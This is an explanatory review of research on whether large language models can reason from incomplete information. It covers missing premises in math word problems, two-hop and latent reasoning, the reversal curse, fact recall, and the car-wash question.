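# Can large language models reason from incomplete information? Evidence from mathematics and word problems

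## What a problem can leave out

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of what came before. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts a huge body of existing text well. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. People ask these models to solve all sorts of problems, but seldom include every fact needed to solve them. Some missing facts are too ordinary to mention, some follow from other facts, and some are known only to the person asking. Researchers who study how models handle missing facts have relied on mathematics, because they can establish exactly which answers a given set of facts allows.

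Many of their tests start from word problems, which are mathematical problems told as short stories, and in particular from those in GSM8K. GSM8K is a benchmark, a fixed collection of problems with known answers and a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It holds about 8,500 grade-school problems, 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Hired workers wrote the problems and other workers solved them. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models that includes GSM8K, a problem went into the set only if the writer's and solver's answers matched. A problem without a single answer would tend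 to fail that check, so GSM8K contains very few of them.

Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters on these problems in two ways. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a full solution before its answer, and 5.2% when it gave the answer alone. Such written-out steps are usually called a chain of thought, a name that comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The paper showed that a big enough model will produce these steps without extra training if its prompt, the text that a user gives it, includes a few worked examples. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 after an example that contained only a bare answer, but it worked through the sum and got 9 after an example that included the steps.

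On GSM8K, eight worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest models in the study. The gain vanished when the model printed a row of dots in place of the reasoning steps or wrote the steps after the answer. The researchers also read 50 chains of thought that had led to correct answers and found that 48 were sound and two had reached the right answer by chance. They left open how closely the written steps match the computation inside the model.

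A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, with no examples in the prompt. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. In much of the training, the model attempts a problem many times and earns a reward for each attempt that ends in the known correct answer. Cobbe and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a model with ordinary training would need 10^16 parameters, some 57,000 times as many as their largest, to solve 80% of GSM8K. Models passed 80% within a few years with far fewer parameters.

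### The answer set

The premises of a problem are the facts that its wording gives, plus any others that the solver may use. Many situations may fit those premises. If S is the set of these situations and q(s) is the answer to the question in situation s, then the answer set is {q(s) : s in S}, the collection of all the possible answers. If the answer set has exactly one member, the problem is determined. If it has several, information is missing. If it has none, the premises contradict each other, because no situation fits them all.

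This problem has only one possible answer: "Anna fits new tyres all round to 3 cars at 50 a tyre. Each car has 4 wheels. What does she pay?" The cars need 12 tyres, which cost 600 in total, so the answer set is {600}.

Without the sentence about the wheels, the answer is still 600, because everyone knows that a car has four wheels. A fact like this, which the wording omits and any competent reader supplies, is an implicit premise. Three-wheeled cars do exist, and allowing for them would make 450, 500 and 550 possible bills too, but nobody reads the problem that way. A problem is well-posed when its stated premises, together with ordinary knowledge, leave exactly one answer, so the shorter version is as well-posed as the longer one.

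If the problem includes the wheels but omits the price, Anna still needs 12 tyres, but we can say only that she pays 12p, where p is the price of one tyre. Common knowledge rules out implausible prices but does not determine the actual one. This is a missing-premise problem because it lacks a necessary fact that common knowledge cannot supply, so more than one answer remains possible.

Finally, the problem could include the price again, along with a statement that Anna fits 10 tyres altogether. New tyres all round on three cars make 12, so no situation matches the description and the answer set is empty. A careless solver could still get 500 by multiplying the 10 tyres by the price, or 600 by overlooking the stated total, and either would look like a finished answer.

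Two consequences follow from the definition. First, adding a premise can rule out situations but never introduce new ones, so the answer set either shrinks or stays the same. Removing a premise either enlarges the set or leaves it unchanged. This is why deleting a sentence can turn a determined problem into a missing-premise problem, as several research groups have done with GSM8K, and why the reply to a well-chosen question can repair it. Second, an unknown quantity need not be a missing premise. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives the example of Janet, who had some eggs and ate one. We can't tell how many she has now, but she has one fewer than before, whatever number she started with. To tell whether a problem can be solved, one therefore has to check whether its unknown quantities affect the answer, not just whether it has any.

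Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express much the same idea in different notation in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* They collect every state of affairs that the available information permits, and count the target as known only if it is the same in all of them. For example, if the task is to identify an animal from the clue that it can swim, the animal is not yet known, because it could be a penguin or a dolphin.

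Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, count the answers that the premises prove rather than the answers they allow. By their definition, a problem has a missing premise if the full list of premises proves exactly one answer and the list with one premise removed does not. For Anna's tyres without a price, their count is zero because no particular sum is provable, while the answer set is infinite. If the premises contradict each other, they prove every answer in standard logic, so every answer counts, while the answer set is empty. Premises that do not contradict each other prove an answer exactly when it is the only one they allow, so the two methods agree on which of these problems have exactly one answer.

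### How much a reader is expected to supply

Whether a premise is implicit or missing depends on what competent readers take for granted, which can be a lot. Some problems in GSM8K require a definition, such as the number of cookies in a dozen, or general knowledge, such as the number of days in a week. Others require vaguer assumptions. In one, Mrs. Lim collects 68 and 82 gallons of milk from her cows on one day and 50 the next morning, sells some, and has 24 left. The question is how much she earned at $3.50 a gallon. The official solution adds up the milk, subtracts 24, and multiplies by the price to get $616. This is right only if she had no milk to begin with and nobody drank or spilled any. The problem states neither assumption, but most teachers would expect pupils to make both.

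A sample problem about a girl named Natalia leaves out a number that general knowledge can't supply, as it can the number of wheels on a car. She sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sold in all. The official answer is 72, from 48 plus 24, but 48 is the number of friends. If each of them bought c clips, the total is 72c, which has the same form as Anna's 12p. The answer 72 assumes that each friend bought one clip. Readers make this assumption because they trust that a school exercise has an answer, and this one otherwise wouldn't. On GSM8K, that trust leads to answers that are marked correct. In a problem with a real gap, the same habit of filling in whatever is needed to get an answer produces a confident wrong one.

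### Ambiguity

A problem can also fail to have one answer because its wording has two meanings. Li and colleagues separate this from missing information by dividing problem solving into two stages. The solver first turns the wording into quantities and relations between them, then works out the quantity that the question asks for. Ambiguity arises at the first stage, when the wording supports more than one set of relations, each of which may be solvable. What they call underspecification arises at the second stage, when there is one set of relations but it lacks a necessary value or relation. In the problem about Janet's eggs, the number she has now equals the number she had minus one, and the number she had is missing.

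Suppose Anna and Ben fit new tyres all round to 3 cars at 50 a tyre, and the question is how much they pay. The bill is 600 if they worked on the same three cars and 1,200 if they did three each. Each reading has one answer, so a solver works out the answer set after choosing a reading. The solver can deal with the ambiguity by giving both totals and saying which reading each belongs to, or by asking which reading was meant. A missing price needs a different remedy, because there is only one reading and no short list of totals covers the possible answers.

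The two faults can occur together, and in everyday requests they are often hard to tell apart. The experiments avoid this by using problems with one clear reading, so a wrong reply is evidence about how the model handles the missing information rather than how it interprets the wording.

### What a good solver does

A solver's simplest task is to combine facts it has. Given 3 cars with 4 wheels each and the price of a tyre, it can work out that 12 tyres are needed and then calculate the bill. This is harder when the problem states none of the facts and the model must combine separate things it learned in training. The solver must also supply premises the problem leaves out, such as that a car has four wheels. Models can fail at this in surprisingly simple cases, such as when they are asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash and must recognise that the car has to be there.

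When no such fact will fill the gap, a good solver notices and reports the gap instead of guessing. If there is someone to ask, it asks for the fact that would settle the problem. In the tyre problem, that fact is the price, not the make of the cars.

Reporting a gap is a form of abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer because the information does not settle one. An abstaining reply can still be useful. For the version without a price, "She pays 12 times the price of a tyre" is correct and abstains only from naming a sum. Fan and colleagues, who measure how often models abstain, count a reply as abstention if the model explicitly identifies the missing premise and then either declines to answer or requests the information. Their measure therefore does not separate reporting a gap from asking about it, although a model may do one well and the other poorly.

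Abstention can also be a mistake. A model that replied to the version without the wheels by asking how many wheels a car has would be wrong, because that problem has an answer, and it would be more irritating than a model that guessed. A program that always replied "not enough information" would get full marks on a test made up only of unanswerable problems. To assess judgement, a tester also needs answerable problems, preferably ones that look nearly the same as the unanswerable ones.

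### Well-posed mathematics in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the best models have little trouble with grade-school sums or even much harder mathematics, provided that the problem is complete. The clearest case is FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes 338 original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4, the top group, contains 43 of them. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that the model had scored 98% on this tier. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, AI systems have now solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI considers it saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the strongest models.

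AI systems have also improved at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six problems over two to three days. In July 2026 models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks, as did seven of the 666 human contestants, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

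AI systems are starting to solve research problems in mathematics too. First Proof (2026) sets them such problems and has experts grade the proofs. In its October 2026 test, the best system solved nine out of ten. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Damon Binder records that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

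The people who set the problems in the benchmarks and the contest guaranteed that each had an answer, and a solver can rely on that guarantee just as Natalia's reader does. FrontierMath's instructions require an answer: a model that has used 660,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, must submit one in its next message. A wrong submission scores zero, the same as no submission, so there is no penalty for guessing. First Proof's October test instead gave wrong proofs negative marks, so a system did better to submit nothing than to submit an error. Even in that test, every problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages.

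An incomplete problem may not have an answer, and the solver has to find out whether it does. Li and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 had difficulty choosing the right question to ask about a problem with missing information, even when they could solve the complete version. Newer models have partly improved on this. Huang and colleagues report that current models reliably handle grade-school equations with quantities removed, but that performance falls as more facts go missing, and that models tend to underestimate how many are missing.

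## Knowing facts and inferring new ones

A model can store every fact needed to answer a question and still get the answer wrong. Suppose someone asks whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year. If the model stored the answer to that question from its training text, it only has to recall it. If it stored only that Biden was born in 1942 and that 1942 is even, it has to infer the answer by combining those two facts. The answer is "no" in both cases, so a correct answer does not show whether the model recalled it or inferred it.

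Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, use the Biden question to distinguish three possible causes. The model may not know the year, may not know what "odd" means, or may know both and fail to connect them. Inference has failed only in the last case. They argue that it is very hard to tell which cause applies to a model trained on the open internet, because nobody controls what the training text contains. Researchers get round this by asking about each fact separately before asking the question that needs both. Some also invent the facts, so that the training text cannot contain a ready-made answer.

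### The compositionality gap

The standard test uses three questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The tester first asks who performed *Imagine* (John Lennon), and then, separately, who John Lennon's spouse is (Yoko Ono). The tester then asks the combined question, which does not mention Lennon, so the model has to identify him itself. Researchers call the combined question a two-hop question, because it takes one hop from the song to the singer and another from the singer to his wife, and they call Lennon the bridge entity.

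The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both component questions correctly. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Press and colleagues found this gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The 2025 paper also found the gap in newer models on a wider range of tasks, such as finding the Spanish word for a word's opposite.

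Here is how the count works, with invented numbers. A tester puts 200 two-hop questions to a model, along with the single questions behind them, and gets these results:

| | Combined question right | Combined question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts known | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| At least one fact missing | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| All questions | 78 | 122 | 200 |

The gap is 48 out of 120, or 40%. The model's overall failure rate, 122 out of 200, is much higher because it includes 74 questions where the model lacked a fact it needed. Dividing the 48 by all 200 questions would give 24%, so anyone comparing gaps from different papers has to check which denominator each one uses. The six successes with a fact missing must come from lucky guesses or memorised answers. Some of the 72 successes where the model knew the facts may too, since a page about *Imagine* could mention Ono. If so, the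 gap understates how often the model fails to infer.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step chains of facts. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, answered all 40 single questions but only 12 of the 20 combined ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. When the researchers reworded the combined questions, it answered 14, and the gap fell to 30 points. The other two models answered 11 or 12. A typical error was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, as if the model had stopped after the first step. Larger tests also find a gap. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models that had answered both sub-questions still failed the combined question up to 18% of the time.

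### The reversal curse

An even simpler inference reverses a single fact. If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on a fact in one order did not learn it in the other.

The researchers wrote facts about invented celebrities. Some training sentences put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. For each order, they wrote 30 facts in 30 wordings apiece. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, continuing its training on this small set of new text. When a question followed the trained order, the largest model gave the exact answer 96.7% of the time if the answer was a name and 50.0% if it was a description. When the question reversed the order, it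 scored 0.1% and 0.0%. It did not rate the correct name as more probable than a random one from the set. Neither changing the model's size nor training it on other facts in both orders made a difference.

The evidence from questions about real people is more tentative. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though it had ten attempts at each question and only one had to be right. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. The likely reason is that far more sentences mention Cruise before his mother than the other way around, but the researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. Llama-1,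 a family of Meta models without that kind of training, was also better at naming the parent than the child.

The reversal curse affects only what a model has learned in training. If the prompt contains "A is B", GPT-4 readily concludes that B is A. It can therefore make the inference, but it fails to recall the stored fact when the question is reversed. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to remedy this by training models on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order and names left intact. These models did far better on reversed questions.

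### Two hops with nothing written down

A language model processes text through a fixed sequence of layers. To answer the *Imagine* question without writing out any steps, it has to identify Lennon in an earlier layer and look up his wife in a later one. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the steps don't appear in the model's output.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for two-hop reasoning inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first hop, identifying the singer, they swapped in another song, such as "Thriller". In about 70% of cases, the model's internal state pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder when the song was "Superstition". To test the second hop, identifying his mother, they strengthened that internal signal.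 In 60% of cases, this moved the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if each had an independent 50% chance.

The results varied widely between types of question. For up to 23% of the types, the researchers found the two-hop route in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models were clearly better at the first hop but hardly better at the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews later studies with similar results, in which a model often retrieves the bridge entity but its higher layers then fail to use it.

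A model tested on real facts may have seen the two facts together in training. Balesni and colleagues therefore fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how such questions work. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. The models recalled these facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but they scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

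Storing facts in the wrong layers doesn't seem to explain the failure. A model that stores Russ's marriage in a late layer and Hay's birthplace in an early one would identify Hay too late to look up her birthplace. But if the facts were scattered at random, they would be in the right order half the time, and the models would score around 50%. The researchers also forced one model to store the marriages in its early layers and the birthplaces in later ones, and it still failed.

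Two other changes did raise models' scores above chance. One was putting both facts in the same training document or in the prompt. The other was combining an invented fact with one from the model's original training. In that experiment, researchers taught Meta's Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked questions that also required a real fact about the language. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions without writing out any reasoning first. No training text could have contained those answers, so the model inferred them. The inference was weak, because even if every correct answer came from a pair of facts that the model could recall, it failed on roughly two thirds of such pairs.

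It is still unclear why inference works with one invented fact but not with two. More recently, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on invented people with questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" A model that could name the friend and give the friend's birthday still failed to combine the two facts when its two-hop training had not included X.

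### Sorting, comparing and ordering

Allen-Zhu and Li tested even smaller steps. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies of up to 20 million people, which included birth dates, birthplaces, universities and employers. They then trained the models to answer questions about some of these people and tested them on the rest, whose biographies had appeared in training but whose questions had not.

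Models recalled a fact well when the question asked for it in the form they had stored. Some models gave a person's full date of birth correctly but struggled when asked for the year alone. Asked whether someone was born in an even month, models failed unless they first wrote down the month, even though they could name everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy and had practised the rule, which covers only twelve months, on 25,000 examples. When they compared two people on an attribute with 100 possible values, they did little better than guessing, even after 2.5 million examples. Practice in writing out the steps did not help models answer without them. Finding a person from a birth date and place was virtually impossible for any model whose training text always put the name first, which is another instance of the reversal curse.

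GPT-4 behaved similarly when asked about real people. It gave the date of birth for 99% of 4,779 celebrities with Wikipedia pages, but it was right only 50.7% of the time when asked whether the birth month was even. When asked which of two celebrities was born earlier, it scored 81.6% across all pairs and 52.3% when both were born between 1900 and 1910. Knowing roughly when each person was born is enough for most pairs, but it doesn't help with two people born in the same decade.

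The model had to recall all these premises from memory. Psychologists often state the premises when they test inference. In a test of transitive inference, for instance, they say that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then ask about A and C. Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025) generated such problems for language models in *ReCogLab*, along with puzzles about who is friends with whom. Most models did well on ten-person friendship networks, however many links separated the two people in the question. On larger networks, they were reliable only up to about six links.

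Nearly all the models did worse when the comparisons came in random order instead of following the chain, although the order doesn't affect the answer. They also did worse when the premises contradicted everyday knowledge. When told that minnows are larger than whales, some models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores on problems about meaningless strings of characters fell between those on contradictory problems and those on problems that agreed with the real world. The premises were enough to determine the answer to every problem, so the lower scores suggest that some models relied on remembered facts instead of the premises.

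### Facts that no document states

The experiments so far test whether a model can combine facts that it has seen one by one. It is harder to infer a fact that no single text contains but many texts jointly imply. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". The five labels stood for Paris (City 50337), São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the location, and added some error to the distances. Each place had 5,045 training examples.

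The researchers then asked the models which country City 50337 is in, which city it is, and what people eat there. The training data contained no such questions, but the models answered them correctly, without written steps, clearly more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. In other tasks, models trained on the results of individual coin flips could state the coin's bias, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that linked them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both. The researchers still call the ability unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions.

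Oddly, the same evidence was less useful to GPT-3.5 in a prompt than in training. Given up to 200 of the training statements and no room to write out steps, it essentially failed to identify the cities. The pattern is the opposite for reversed facts, which a model handles easily in a prompt but fails to learn in training. The researchers chose tasks to highlight learning in training and did not try hard to make the prompts work, so we can conclude little from the comparison about which is better in general. Still, a model's failure to infer something in one setting is poor evidence that it cannot do so in the other.

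### Answering at once in 2026

Recent models are much better at latent reasoning than the ones in these early studies. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt published *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, with new questions about real facts. One asks for the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt chose pairs of facts that few texts would mention together, and question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%.

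Without written steps, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Opus 4 beat the later Opus 4.5. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because Google does not let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this and marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong, but he sees a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

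Greenblatt also used the results to settle a prediction by Leo Gao, who guessed in January 2023 that future models would go on struggling to combine facts without written steps. Gao proposed two test questions. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, and Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each got it right all 128 times. The harder one asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time, and Opus 4.5 never did. These scores suggest that much of the weakness at such tasks was a matter of degree, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li had concluded from their experiments that it is inherent to language models.

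Size and training data probably account for part of the change. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later paper in the same series as Allen-Zhu and Li's, reports on models trained from scratch on public text. Every model scored at least 99.1% on one-hop questions about someone's year of birth. On two-hop questions, most models were near random guessing, and only the largest ordinary ones, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%. Most of that lead disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

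### Facts that a model holds but does not recall

Measuring the compositionality gap relies on the tester being able to find out which single facts a model holds. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, complicates this by separating two possible causes of a wrong answer. Either the model never stored the fact, or it stored the fact but cannot retrieve it.

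The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a direct question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that text. Two followed the article's order (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (who first played at the Boardwalk?). To pass the recall test, a model had to answer each of the four correctly in most of its attempts. The researchers ran 13 models with and without thinking, their term for written reasoning before the answer, and graded about 4.5 million replies.

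The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without thinking and 11–12% even with thinking. Larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better. As Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, and failed recall caused a growing share of their remaining errors.

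The models had the most trouble recalling obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Reversed questions were also harder, except when the models could choose from a list of answers. Recognising the name of the Boardwalk's first act is easier than producing it, as it is for people. This fits the view that models fail reversed questions because they cannot find a fact they have stored.

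Both measures depend on how they are defined. The article's text might help a model guess a fact it never stored, though the researchers tried to pick facts that no one could guess and switched thinking off for this test. A model that answers three of the four questions correctly still counts as failing to recall the fact, and a looser standard would lower the 26–34% figure. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so models have probably stored less of what appears only in obscure documents.

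### What writing out the steps adds

Balesni and colleagues suggest why written steps help with two-hop questions. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. To answer directly, it has to convert the output into the input internally, and training on single facts doesn't teach it to do this. Once the model writes "Hay", the name becomes part of the text it reads, and the rest of the question is ordinary recall. The second lookup also starts again from the first layer, so it no longer matters where the model stored each fact. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their finding that the same models fail when they answer directly and succeed when they answer in two sentences.

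Writing out steps also helps models recall single facts, even though there is nothing to break down. In the Google study, thinking let the reasoning models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. It also narrowed GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigates why thinking helps, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off.

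Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation alone. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The gain levelled off as the filler grew longer, and very long filler made the answers worse. Greenblatt saw a similar benefit in newer models. Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score rose from 46% to 60% when he put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. In the 2022 chain-of-thought study, however, a row of dots brought no gain.

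The content of the reasoning matters more. Models tend to write down facts related to the question, and these appear to help them find the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. But models can also invent related facts. The researchers checked the facts in the models' reasoning with the help of web search and found that reasoning containing an invented fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

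Some of the gap still remains. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning models do not reason their best on recall questions by default. Telling them to think step by step still helps, though they do not need this instruction for mathematics, and further training can teach them to search their memory better. Written steps also do not supply premises that the model lacks. In the Google study, thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that a model had not stored, compared with up to 65% of those it had.

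## Supplying facts that a problem leaves unstated

Unstated facts troubled artificial intelligence researchers long before large language models existed. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) explained the difficulty in *Circumscription* with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two people. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. McCarthy gives a safe solution that takes eleven crossings.

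McCarthy imagines someone solving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle who suggests going half a mile upstream and crossing the river by a bridge. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. If the setter rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When the setter gives up and reveals the solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. The setter could keep adding exclusions forever, but ordinary readers don't need them because they assume that the boat works and that there is no other way across.

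McCarthy's remedy, which he called circumscription, is a formal rule for making such assumptions. It lets a program conclude that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the problem's text and common knowledge. These don't imply that there is a bridge, so the program concludes that there is none. If someone adds that there is a bridge a mile upstream, the program has to withdraw that conclusion. In standard logic a new premise never undoes a conclusion, so McCarthy called this kind of reasoning non-monotonic.

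The same thing happens with Anna's tyres. Adding that her cars are three-wheelers changes the answer set from {600} to {450} rather than narrowing it, because the new fact cancels the implicit premise that each car has four wheels. The rule that a new premise can only shrink the answer set holds as long as the solver keeps all the other premises.

McCarthy also saw that these assumptions deserve less trust outside puzzles. A puzzle solver may take it as settled that there is no bridge, but someone who met the six travellers at a real river would treat that as a guess and look around. A language model receives both exercises and practical requests as text and has to work out which it has been given. It can go wrong by failing to supply a premise that any competent reader would, or by acting on one that does not apply.

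### The car-wash question

A well-known recent example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the person who first posted the question had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

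In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question through Opper, a service that provides access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 42 chose walking, nearly always reasoning that 50 metres is a short distance. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 were never right.

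Some correct answers had nothing to do with the car's location. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the first try because walking burns calories that the walker must replace with food, and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time.

People do not always supply the missing premise either. Wunderlich had the polling company Rapidata give 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose driving. Some of the others may have answered without thinking.

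Models released since then have done better, though unevenly. In a later Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving because the car has to be at the wash. When Opper reworded the question for a poll of four models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to take the car, while GPT-5.4 recommended a five-minute walk. GPT-5.4 made the same mistake at its highest reasoning setting in *Historical run · GPT vs Opus · May 2026* (2026), where it answered 93 of 94 reasoning questions correctly and missed only the car wash. Most answers in larger polls were still to walk. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 driving, and in another Opper poll 36 of 49 votes went to walking.

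None of these tests covers models from autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. A correct answer from a new model would also be weaker evidence than it was in February, because the question is now so famous that its answer is probably in the training data.

### How distance competes with the unstated fact

One explanation of the failure, from chorrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II*, is that the short distance, which training text strongly associates with walking, conflicts with the need to have the car at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each consideration influences the model's answer.

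They used seven open-weight models, which are models whose parameters anyone can download: five from the Qwen series and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers asked the question, added "Final:" and read off the probabilities that each model gave to WALK and DRIVE as the next word, without letting it write anything. They combined the two into a score:

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

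A positive score means the model favours walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 (odds of about nine to one) to +13.8 (nearly a million to one). Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving.

The researchers then changed the distance in steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The right answer is to drive at every distance. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. If a model worked out that the car has to be at the car wash, distance would not matter and its score would stay below zero throughout. Instead, the scores for the two errands followed nearly the same curve. If d is the distance, then

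s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

where δ is a roughly constant negative number. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee: first distance favouring driving | Car wash: first distance favouring driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | none up to 100 km | 3 km |
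| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The unstated requirement therefore affected every model, lowering the scores by 2.0 to 10.1 points on average, but in six models a short distance outweighed it. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Distance still affected its car-wash scores, which fell as the distance grew.

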